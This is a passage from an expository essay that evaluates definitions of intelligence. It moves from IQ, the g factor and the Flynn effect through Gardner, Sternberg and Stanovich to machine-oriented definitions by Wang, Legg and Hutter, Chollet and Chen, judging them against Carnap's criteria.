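Here *λᵢ* is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *τᵢ* is the average score of people for whom *g* is zero. If only *g* rises between two generations, the average score on each test must rise in proportion to its *λᵢ*. Suppose *λᵢ* is 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. A rise in *g* of one standard deviation, or 15 points, would raise the three scores by 13.5, 12 and 10.5 points. If the actual gains are 4, 3 and 20 points, a rise in *g* alone cannot explain them, because the score on puzzles, which depend least on *g*, has risen most. At least one *τᵢ* must have changed, so that people with the same *g* now do better on puzzles than their grandparents did.

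Gains in IQ scores have been uneven. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five data sets on rising scores, and changes in the underlying factors could not fully explain the gains in any of them. *To g or Not to g?* studied 1,187 American children who took three versions of a Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on the nonverbal parts rose more than their dependence on *g* would predict, and scores on the verbal parts rose less. Some of the increase may still be an increase in *g*, but we can't tell how much from the total score.

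But invariance sometimes holds. German scores fell between 2012 and 2022 and passed the test of invariance, so a change in what the questions measure can't explain the fall.

The reply is also unavailable to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to do well on a given test, since a higher score then means more intelligence. Only someone who identifies intelligence with a factor behind the scores can say that scores rose without intelligence rising. Boring's other definition, the common factor, is therefore much easier to reconcile with the Flynn effect than his slogan is.

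A simpler solution is to limit the definition to comparisons between people of about the same age and generation. This keeps nearly all the findings about school, work and survival, since they come from such comparisons. But we can then no longer use IQ scores to judge whether people have become more intelligent, a question that makes sense in ordinary English.

### Revising the everyday concept

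We could instead change what we mean by "intelligent". Flynn's later work partly does this. He thought that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, which few people had needed to do in 1900. A child today who is asked what dogs and rabbits have in common says that both are mammals and gets full marks. A child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which shows a sound understanding of both animals but scores badly.

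On this account our ancestors were not stupid, and the gains are real improvements in a particular way of thinking. We would have to say which skills have improved instead of treating intelligence as one quantity that rises or falls. The Austrian results fit this account fairly well, since scores there rose while the different abilities became less closely connected.

The revision is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the test-based definition. We trust a thermometer over our skin because we can explain why our skin misleads us. But schooling and habits of thought explain the low scores that people in the 1920s would have got, and that explanation gives us no reason to think less of their intelligence.

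## Broad and narrow definitions of human intelligence

People who seemed capable but scored badly were a problem for intelligence tests from early on. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, retells the psychologist Trabue's story of a woman who did very badly on the tests. Trabue wrote, "I insist that she is intelligent," and reported that she became housekeeper at one of the finest hotels on Fifth Avenue, where she directed about fifty maids, three carpenters, two decorators and a plumber.

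Psychologists who agree with Trabue can broaden the definition of intelligence to include the housekeeper's abilities, as Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg did. Keith Stanovich would rather limit "intelligence" to what the tests measure and use other words for the rest of good thinking. Spearman and Arthur Jensen preferred to study *g* and leave the word "intelligence" out of science.

### Gardner's violinist and athlete

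Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, published his theory of multiple intelligences in 1983. In a chapter called *In a Nutshell*, he asks readers to think of a brilliant chess player, a world-class violinist and a champion athlete. He then asks why intelligence tests fail to identify these people if they are intelligent in what they do, and what makes their achievements possible if they are not.

Gardner argues that people have several intelligences. Each is a biologically based capacity to process a certain kind of information, and it lets people solve problems or make things that matter in their culture. His 1983 list had seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalist intelligence, for telling apart plants, animals and the like. To count as an intelligence, an ability had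 to meet most of eight criteria. Musical ability qualified partly because brain damage can destroy it, and because some autistic children play an instrument beautifully but can't otherwise communicate.

Many teachers welcomed Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. In an ASCD interview, *The First Seven. . . and the Eighth*, Gardner said it matched a sense that the existing tests "only skimmed the surface". But people can believe that tests miss important abilities without believing that all those abilities are intelligence. When Sternberg and his colleagues studied what Americans meant by "intelligence", they found a social competence factor, which supports Gardner's interpersonal intelligence, but no musical or athletic factor.

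Gardner's explanation of why he chose the word "intelligence" also suggests that he departed from ordinary usage. In *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2011) is confident that a book called "Seven Talents" would have attracted less attention. He adds in *Multiple Intelligences in 2026* that even critical readers would have agreed that there are many talents and then dropped the subject. If so, "talent" was already an acceptable word for much of his list. Talent and years of practice also answer his question about the violinist, since they explain the achievement whether or not we call it intelligence.

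### Visser's test of the eight categories

Beth Visser tested Gardner's theory of eight intelligences in a thesis that became *Beyond g*, a 2006 article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. She gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence and a separate test of general mental ability. The results showed a positive manifold and a large general factor. All the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not. A mathematical reasoning test and a task that involved classifying things from nature depended most on the general factor, although Gardner puts them under different intelligences.

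With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so musical ability could still have a weak link with general ability. Even so, the results are a problem for Gardner, because the abilities that people most readily call intelligence correlate with one another, and those that show little correlation with them are largely the ones people call talents.

Gardner replies that no experiment can prove his theory right or wrong, because it draws together evidence from many fields. But he says he might merge musical and spatial intelligence if he became convinced they were highly correlated, so he accepts that correlations matter. He also claims that strength in language, logic or spatial thinking doesn't predict strength in the other two. Visser's results and a century of research on mental tests contradict this.

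The results don't show that intelligence is a single thing. According to Education Next's *Reframing the Mind*, most specialists in mental measurement accept a hierarchy like Carroll's, which includes separate linguistic and spatial abilities. Gardner's theory has inspired many schools, but that doesn't make it fruitful in Carnap's sense, which requires a concept to support many general statements. The claim that the intelligences are independent has led to few such statements, and the best-known one, that strength in one intelligence doesn't predict strength in another, seems to be false.

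### Sternberg's successful intelligence

Sternberg's theory of successful intelligence is less broad. It covers the analytical, creative and practical thinking that people use to reach their goals in the society they live in. The practical part fits ordinary usage well, since it includes the housekeeper and the farmer who can't read but gives good advice. The creative part fits less clearly, because people often call someone intelligent but not very creative. Linn (1989), in *Intelligence: Measurement, Theory, and Public Policy*, reports that Sternberg himself once asked for a broader concept of intelligence but treated creativity and wisdom as distinct from it.

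The theory has led to predictions that could have failed. The textbook chapter *Theories of Multiple Intelligences* describes work by Sternberg and his collaborators, supported by the organisation that runs the SAT, an American college admissions test. They asked people to think up captions for cartoons or work out how to move a large bed up a winding staircase. These broader assessments predicted first-year college grades better and showed smaller differences between ethnic groups.

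Predicting grades is a fairly demanding standard for cartoon-caption tasks, because conventional tests have an advantage that these tasks lack. McClelland (1973) pointed out that many of Binet's original tests came from exercises that French teachers used in class.

But better predictions don't show that the new tasks measure intelligence. Asking students how many hours a week they study would probably improve the predictions too, and nobody would call the answer a measure of intelligence. The evidence suggests that colleges should consider more than conventional test scores, but we can't tell from it whether to call the additional abilities intelligence.

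### Stanovich's case for a narrow sense

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Stanovich argues that broad definitions of intelligence defeat their own purpose. He imagines people who think that car buyers care too much about horsepower, and who therefore start to speak of "braking horsepower", "cornering horsepower" and "comfort horsepower". He expects that this would only make engine power seem more important. Talk of practical or musical intelligence, he argues, likewise raises the prestige of IQ tests, when its proponents want to lower it. The analogy makes this prediction about how people respond to words plausible, but does not prove it.

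Keith Stanovich proposes using "intelligence" to mean the mental abilities measured by intelligence tests (MAMBIT) and studying rationality separately, where rationality means choosing actions that suit one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. If we defined intelligence to include making good decisions, the claim that intelligent people make better decisions would be partly true by definition, and we would need a new word to ask whether people with high test scores decide well. With two concepts, we can measure each and find out how closely they are related.

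Stanovich and West (2014), in an article also called *What intelligence tests miss*, give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost £1.10, where the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard said the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5 pence. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because able people can often get a problem wrong and still do better than others. Scores on the short test that contains this problem correlate at about 0.4 with measures of mental ability.

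Stanovich has better evidence from other errors. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases had no correlation with ability. One was the framing effect, in which people judge the same thing differently when the wording changes, as when "75% lean" beef sounds better than "25% fat". In designs where each participant sees only one wording, participants cannot notice the inconsistency and correct it. Stanovich and West did find that abler people were less prone to some other errors, such as belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion.

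Stanovich and his colleagues later built a test of rational thinking with twenty subtests. An interview by Hale (2016) gives the correlations between intelligence and four of these subtests. The table also includes myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's own opinions, which Stanovich and West found to be almost unrelated to intelligence in university students. The last row comes from *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021).

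| Measure of rational thinking | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding myside bias | About 0 | About 0% |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| Working out expected value | 0.21 | 4% |
| Resisting framing effects | 0.28 | 8% |
| Rejecting conspiracy beliefs | 0.34 | 12% |
| Common factor in several reasoning tests | 0.54 | 29% |

As in the studies of job performance, range restriction probably makes the correlations among university students too low. If scores are 50% more spread out in the population than among students, a student correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 0.43 in the population, but a correlation of zero remains zero.

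Burgoyne and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing 331 people with a wide range of ability. They also compared statistical factors instead of raw scores, which helps explain why their correlation of 0.54 is higher than the other figures. It is still far below 1, and about the same as the average correlation between intelligence and school grades, which are different things.

The evidence supports distinguishing rationality from intelligence, but it doesn't show that rationality is as unified as intelligence, since only some of the rationality tests in the 2021 study shared a common factor. Measuring the two separately still seems useful. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research in which people with poor decision-making skills had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers accounted for their ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

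Stanovich's definition does less well on similarity to ordinary usage. His narrow sense leaves out the housekeeper's skill at running a hotel, although practical problem solving was one of the main things that people in Sternberg's study meant by intelligence. The definition does fit ordinary usage in separating intelligence from rationality. He cites surveys suggesting that people already distinguish the two, and we can say without contradiction that an intelligent person did something foolish. But separating rationality from test performance only requires a different name for each, and the name for test performance doesn't have to be "intelligence". Stanovich's reason for using that name is practical: the tests already have that label, and he thinks they will dominate how people understand the word whatever psychologists decide.

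### Spearman's and Jensen's case for *g*

Spearman thought that "intelligence" had "so many meanings that finally it has none". One of his examples was the disagreement over whether it includes memory. The American army's tests left memory out, while Binet's included it, although Binet said that memory only simulates intelligence. Thorndike included it in one of his tests and left it out of another. Ordinary speakers were also inconsistent, saying "How intelligent of you to remember that" but then excusing a lapse as merely a matter of memory.

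Terman argued that psychologists could measure intelligence before they could define it, just as physicists had measured electricity before they knew what it was. Spearman replied that a physicist must at least know which of several instruments is connected to the current. Psychologists who couldn't agree on whether memory was part of intelligence didn't know whether to count a memory test as a measure of it.

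His alternative was to define *g* by a pattern in the correlations. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on, then any four tests should satisfy

*r*₁₂*r*₃₄ − *r*₁₄*r*₂₃ = 0.

In Spearman's invented example, 0.80 × 0.09 − 0.30 × 0.24 = 0. The equation holds when the tests share only one factor. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with that factor, so both terms of the equation multiply the same four numbers. Spearman defined *g* as whatever the tests share, much as a gambler can pick out a card by betting on its back without seeing its face. For him, this definition left open whether *g* should be called "intelligence."

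This makes *g* much more exact than "intelligence", and it gives psychologists something to look for in any set of tests. Spearman estimated that the influence of *g* relative to specific ability was 15 to 1 for talent in classics but only 1 to 4 for talent in music, which agrees fairly well with Visser's results a century later. But some pairs of tests did not satisfy the equation. For example, marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation were too highly correlated. Spearman attributed this to an overlap between their specific abilities, and ruled that two tasks count as different only as long as the equation holds. This rule is reasonable for two Latin exams, but if applied freely it could protect the theory from almost any counterexample.

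Jensen titled one chapter of *The g Factor* (1998) "The Trouble with 'Intelligence'". The success of *g* is a stronger reason to drop the word "intelligence" than the lack of an agreed definition, because psychologists can study *g* without defending its fit with ordinary usage. A task force of the American Psychological Association noted in 1996 that research rarely begins with fully agreed definitions, though it may lead to them.

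### The everyday sense in schools and courts

Boring regretted the word "intelligence" but thought its narrow sense harmless as long as everyone remembered it. People outside psychology have little reason to remember it. Linn writes that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, and that the popular version adds the idea of an inherited, unchangeable capacity. Someone who expects a test to measure that capacity may trust a low score too much. Linn notes that the same expectation can lead people to reject every test, because no test measures such a capacity.

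Schools can do lasting harm by treating a test score as a measure of intelligence in the everyday sense. Spearman asked whether teachers should brand a child for life because of tests that might reflect only keenness to show off. Gardner describes programmes for gifted children that admit a child with an IQ of 130 and turn away one with 129. In the narrow sense, the second child did slightly worse on one test and might do better next week. If the school tells the parents that their child isn't gifted, they may take this as a judgement about everything the child could ever do.

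The same confusion has reached the courts. According to Linn, Barbara Lerner argued that social scientists had encouraged the false idea that intelligence is unalterable. She thought that this and other false doctrines had distorted judicial decisions and held back the education of black students, whom the judges meant to help. A judge who believes that intelligence tests are meant to measure a fixed capacity might see a low score as an insult to the child and forbid the test. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys instead defined intelligence as the intellectual skills a person has acquired so far. Under that definition, a low score could be a reason to teach the child better.

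A new name doesn't reliably prevent such misreadings. The "Scholastic Aptitude Test" became the "Scholastic Assessment Test", and now the letters "SAT" stand for nothing. But Gardner observes that people still add up the verbal and mathematics scores and rate one another on a single intellectual scale. Psychologists also still use the old word for *g*. Visser and Burgoyne and colleagues both call their statistical factor "general intelligence".

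The word "biased" causes the same trouble. A review of Jensen's work in The New York Review of Books complained that his proof that IQ tests aren't "biased" used the statistical meaning of the word and not the public's. Statisticians may call a test unbiased if the same score predicts the same results for members of different groups. Most people who call the tests biased mean that deprivation has lowered some groups' scores. Both can be right, just as a tape measure can accurately measure a child whose growth was stunted by hunger.

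A new term such as *g* does make it easier to check whether a finding applies to intelligence in the everyday sense. Teachers who read that a pupil has a low *g* can ask for evidence that *g* is what they mean by intelligence. If the report says "low intelligence" instead, they can easily miss the claim that the two are the same. When deciding what to teach, they might learn more from a report that the pupil knows few words and struggles with matrix puzzles.

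## Definitions proposed for both people and machines

People know roughly what they mean when they ask whether a pupil is intelligent, but it is less clear what they mean when they ask this about a machine. As Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence, until computers could do both easily. People then decided that arithmetic took less intelligence than they had thought, and hardly anyone concluded that calculators were intelligent. A definition that covers both people and machines therefore has to fit usage that is fairly settled for people and much less settled for machines.

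We could avoid the difficulty by defining human and machine intelligence separately. Chen objects that "more intelligent" should mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". If it doesn't, we can't compare a person with a machine.

### Wang's five kinds of definition

Pei Wang had already applied Carnap's requirements to AI, and did so at greater length in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He thinks that requiring similarity to ordinary usage rules out definitions that are too narrow or too broad. In his view, a definition must apply to ordinary human beings, or it would be about something other than intelligence. It shouldn't depend on human biology or history, because that would rule out intelligent machines from the start. It also shouldn't be so broad that it includes a program for sorting lists, which most people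 don't consider intelligent.

Wang changes the meaning of fruitfulness. Carnap wanted concepts that appear in many laws, whereas Wang wants a definition that gives researchers a clear goal and guides the design of their systems. A definition can meet either criterion without meeting the other. Temperature appears in many laws, but an engineer can't work out what to build from its definition. A definition of "chair" is enough to build a chair from, though it isn't part of any scientific law.

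He sorts definitions of AI by what a machine would have to share with people.

| Type | What the machine must share with people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Rules out intelligence without a human-like brain |
| Behaviour | Outward behaviour | An intelligent alien would fail |
| Capability | The ability to solve hard problems | It is unclear which problems require intelligence |
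| Function | Abilities such as learning, planning and reasoning | Researchers develop them separately, on incompatible assumptions |
| Principle | A general rule that links experience to behaviour | Many researchers doubt that such a rule exists |

The best-known behavioural standard is Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Turing offered it as one sufficient sign of thinking and accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person.

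A definition based on capability has to specify which problems require intelligence. If every problem does, AI is just another name for computing. If only the problems that people alone can solve require it, a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine solves it. Chess would have stopped requiring intelligence once computers played it well, although the game hadn't changed.

Wang doesn't think the five types will lead to the same machine in the end. Even a perfect copy of a brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and human experiences.

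### Adaptation with too little knowledge

Wang's own definition belongs to the last type. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and speed. It must work in real time, which means that tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also handle new kinds of tasks.

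Suppose a driver has ten minutes to reach a hospital in an unfamiliar city and finds the main road closed. She has no map and no time to try every street, so she relies on what she has learned about other cities. A navigation program with a complete map calculates the shortest route. Wang wouldn't call the program intelligent, even if it finds a better route than the driver.

He uses "adaptation" to mean changes that a system makes during its own lifetime because of its experience, which excludes the evolution of a species. The word refers to the attempt, not the result, so a system that adjusts sensibly to the past has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as instinct in an animal or ordinary computation in a machine.

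This definition deals fairly well with the four cases that were problems for test-based definitions. It includes the farmer who can't read, and also the crow that makes tools, provided the crow learns from experience. It excludes the program built only for matrix puzzles. It also includes the six-month-old infant, about whom ordinary speakers have no firm view.

The definition doesn't by itself provide a way to measure intelligence. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes measuring how fast a system's problem-solving improves rather than how good it already is. Suppose two programs each solve 80 puzzles out of 100 today, but a year ago the first solved 80 and the second only 20. The second has shown more intelligence in Wang's sense. He argues that present skill is a reasonable guide to learning ability among people because they start life with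 similar abilities. Computers don't start out with similar abilities, since a programmer may have built the skill in. This would explain why a test that works fairly well for people could be a poor measure of a machine's intelligence.

### The replies of 2020

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's article and, the following year, several replies. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept most of his definition but think that success at tasks should count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that the definition might leave out.

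Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert" as having so much knowledge, and so many ways of solving each problem, that it rarely lacks what it needs. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light, and a record of its speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something impressive but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably find food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since we would struggle to feed or shelter ourselves without our culture's knowledge and technology.

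The composer is a weak counterexample. Nobody has a procedure that reliably produces a great symphony, so the composer has insufficient knowledge in Wang's sense, at least while composing. The bee is a better counterexample, but people disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Colvin, for example, didn't count the instincts of bees as intelligent. An experienced doctor would be a clearer case. If she has seen so many patients that she recognises nearly every illness at once, she seldom needs to adapt, yet we would usually call her intelligent because of what she can do.

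Giving more weight to success would bring the definition closer to how we talk about the doctor. But it would also reopen the question of which tasks require intelligence, a question Wang raised against definitions based on capability. Crosby and Shevlin suggest also counting the task's complexity, but they don't explain how to measure it.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects to the search for a single definition. He favours a "big tent", in which researchers with different definitions work side by side. He prefers to define AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by the way people sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies usually work quite differently from people. He thinks researchers will need different definitions as their knowledge and tools improve.

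Stone and Wang are partly defining different things. Rapaport (2020) notes in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that Wang defines intelligence, not AI. Stone's definition describes a field of research and can be as broad as the work its researchers do. It would help a journal editor decide which papers to print, but not whether a particular machine is intelligent.

Stone also argues that Wang's definition isn't exact, because nobody could understand it without the two and a half pages of explanation that follow. This objection is weak if the explanation settles how to use the terms. Astronomers also had to explain what it means for a planet to clear its neighbourhood. The definition is inexact in a more serious way, because it leaves open how short of knowledge or resources a system has to be. A chess program has insufficient resources, since it can't examine every possible game. If it also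 adjusts its play a little after each defeat, we could reasonably argue either way about whether it meets the definition.

Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. The respondents included researchers and AI engineers, so the result shows what specialists find acceptable, which may differ from what most people mean by "intelligence".

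### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter used the definitions they had collected to sum up intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this idea as a formula.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game or test fits this pattern, and the agent can be a person, a dog or a program.

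The intelligence of an agent *π* is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

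Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 counts as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Suppose there were only two environments, chess and a switching game adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples. In the switching game, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The table uses invented figures to compare a simple learner with a program that plays only chess. On the first machine, the switching game has a complexity of 3 bits and chess has a complexity of 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024.

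| Agent | Reward in switching game | Reward in chess | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.039 |
| Chess program | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.026 | 0.253 |

On the first machine, the learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.113, and easily beats the chess program. If both environments counted equally, the chess program would win by 1.2 to 1.0.

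### How well the formula fits ordinary usage

The formula fits the common view that a machine which can do only one thing isn't very intelligent. Legg and Hutter work out that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would get a very low score. Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

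Legg and Hutter also conclude that Deep Blue is less intelligent than a program that merely records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. This is harder to accept, because many people would hesitate to call either program intelligent, let alone to rank the second above Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score, but they suggest that some learning programs might score almost as well. If one of those programs scored higher than an ordinary adult, we would probably conclude that the formula was wrong.

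The weights also make the range of environments much narrower than the informal definition suggests. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest.

Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter most sharply about whether a definition of intelligence should mention resources. Legg and Hutter consider this superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, does roughly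 this with unlimited computing power. It is therefore the most intelligent agent by their definition but isn't intelligent by Wang's.

The example of the rat shows that brain size doesn't matter, but it leaves open whether time does. If one person solves a puzzle in a minute and another needs a week, most of us would take the difference as some evidence about their intelligence. Wang seems closer to ordinary usage here, though it would be odd to insist on speed if a slow machine could solve problems that everyone else had failed to solve.

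### A score that nobody can calculate

No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter answer that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one without any pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every pattern, but if we defined randomness by a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Likewise, if we defined intelligence by a particular set of puzzles, someone could build an unintelligent program that solved them all. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents in a sample of environments.

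This reply is good but limited. Carnap allowed a logical or mathematical concept to be fruitful by appearing in theorems, which doesn't require anyone to measure it. By that standard, the formula should lead to interesting theorems about intelligent agents, and a second problem is more damaging there.

The complexity of an environment depends on the machine that runs the programs, called the reference machine. Suppose we switch to a reference machine that has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits to describe and the switching game takes 6. The weights become 1/4 and 1/64, and the last column of the table shows the chess program far ahead, even though neither agent has changed.

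The choice of machine matters less for measuring complexity. A program that translates between two machines has a fixed length, so switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. But in the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves a weight, so a switch that lowers the complexity of chess by only 8 bits makes chess count 256 times as much.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large it could be. They take any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, and choose the weights so that one environment dominates all the others. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives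 no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built for these weights follows the policy almost everywhere, because departing from it looks disastrous. If the policy is bad, AIXI therefore scores badly by ordinary weights. They conclude that AIXI can score as close as we like to the minimum and any computable policy as close as we like to the maximum, which makes the measure "entirely subjective".

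Nobody would choose such weights in practice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers the natural response of allowing only reasonable machines, for example those that need only a short program to translate from some standard machine, but finds that the problem remains because someone still has to choose the standard machine. That choice is much like a psychologist's choice of questions for an IQ test. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid that kind of choice by relying on computation, which doesn't belong to any culture.

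The formula is precise, but its fruitfulness is doubtful even by Carnap's standard for mathematical concepts. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* is sceptical that anyone will prove interesting general properties of the measure, because any such result would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or be too weak to matter. It still credits Legg and Hutter with showing that a mathematical definition of intelligence is possible, and their work gave later researchers something definite to criticise.

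### Chollet's learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Wang quotes the full definition, which covers a range of tasks and accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two equally good chess players have played a hundred games and ten million games, the first has learned more efficiently. A program whose skill comes entirely from its programmers has learned nothing, so by this definition its skill is no evidence of intelligence.

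This definition fits the way teachers talk about quick learners, and it is consistent with Wang's view that skill and intelligence need separate measurements. It fits less well with our calling someone intelligent for what they already understand. It is also hard to make exact, because we would need a common measure of what a child and a computer each knew at the start.

Chen criticises Chollet's definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power. This seems to misread it, since there would be no point in taking experience into account if everyone had an unlimited supply. He also objects that the definition would make machines far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But Chollet measures efficiency by the experience a learner needs, not the time it takes, so a machine that needs a hundred thousand examples to learn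 what a child learns from three is inefficient, however quickly it processes them.

Another of Chen's objections is harder to answer. One student may learn fast at first and slow down near the end, while another starts slowly but learns the last tenth faster. Neither is the more efficient learner unless we choose a point at which to compare them.

### Chen's verdicts on six definitions

Chen uses all four of Carnap's requirements to look for a definition that allows fair comparisons between people and AI systems. Since we can't know in advance which laws a definition will lead to, he judges its fruitfulness by two signs. One is testability, meaning that there is a reasonable and affordable way to measure what it defines. The other, which he calls reflection, is that a person or system that does better on the test should also tend to do better in similar real-world situations, other things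 being equal. He rejects any definition that does badly on one of the four requirements, and from the rest he looks for the one that best balances all four.

His verdicts are in words, not numbers. The table sums them up, with his own proposal in the last row.

| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Too narrow | Good, unless machines get their own tests | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor |
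| Solving complex problems | Mixed | Poor | Doubtful | Excellent |
| Maximising reward | Poor | Mixed | Hard to compare people with AI | Excellent |
| Adapting to environments | Too broad | Can be high | Hard to test | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor | Doubtful | Satisfactory | Weak |
| Predicting | Incomplete | Mixed | High | Excellent |
| Predicting and benefiting | Best | Improved | High | Slightly weaker |

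Chen accepts that IQ has been very fruitful in research on people. But IQ tests exclude infants, animals and people who can't read. He also doubts that a machine's score would predict much about its other abilities, since engineers can build a program just for IQ tests, or a program's training data may contain similar questions.

He rejects complex problem solving mainly because nobody has defined "complex". He also imagines a man inside a robot with superhuman strength and speed. The man can solve many more problems, but he hasn't become more intelligent. He argues against reward with the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat now or more later. Someone who always takes the largest reward at each moment would eat the marshmallow, although we think waiting is more intelligent. He thinks adaptation is too broad because viruses infect several species and tardigrades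 survive freezing. Prediction alone is not enough, since a weather-forecasting system predicts well and few people call it intelligent.

Chen repairs this last definition by defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He distinguishes two forms of prediction. Someone makes a spontaneous prediction when planning a journey, by working out what might happen and revising the plan when new information arrives. Someone makes a reactive prediction when jumping out of the way of a truck, without time to reason. The ability to benefit, which he calls "gainability", consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. If two people foresee a large olive harvest, the one who reserves the olive presses and later rents them out at a profit shows more intelligence than the one who only waits for cheaper oil.

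### Whether the verdicts follow from the criteria

Several of Chen's examples don't count against the definitions he uses them on. Tardigrades didn't learn to survive freezing, so they don't meet Wang's definition, which requires a system to adapt through its own experience. Chen discusses this definition together with Legg and Hutter's, but an example that refutes one may not refute the other. The marshmallow example doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's definition, because they add up rewards over the whole future. In their example of a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a large reward for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom and gets a lower score. Chen anticipates this kind of reply and answers that a good result might be luck. Luck could explain a good result in one trial, but it is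 unlikely to explain good results over a thousand trials.

Chen's verdicts on fruitfulness are more clearly uneven. He calls his own definition highly testable because researchers can use microworlds, which are simulations such as a shop that has to make a profit. He imagines testing a laundry robot by asking it when to hang out the clothes and then measuring how wet they are. But microworlds come from research on complex problem solving, which he marks down on testability. If microworlds make his definition testable, they should help make the other one testable too.

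The same thing happens with real-world performance. To argue against defining intelligence as complex problem solving, Chen describes an AI that predicts well which Japanese men aged 25 to 40 will be good borrowers, but does little better than guess about a 50-year-old American. Four definitions later, he credits prediction with carrying over well from tests to the real world. But this AI fails at prediction, so the example should count at least as much against defining intelligence as prediction, and against Chen's own definition.

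Chen's proposal also has the problem of the man in the robot, because a strong robot benefits more from the same prediction than a weak one, and a rich person can reserve more olive presses than a poor one. He would answer that a simulation can give everyone the same body and resources. That is true, but someone who defines intelligence as solving problems can give the same answer. Chen also objects to comparing rewards, because a person may play a game for fun while a machine plays for points. Comparing benefits raises the same difficulty, since what benefits someone depends on what they want.

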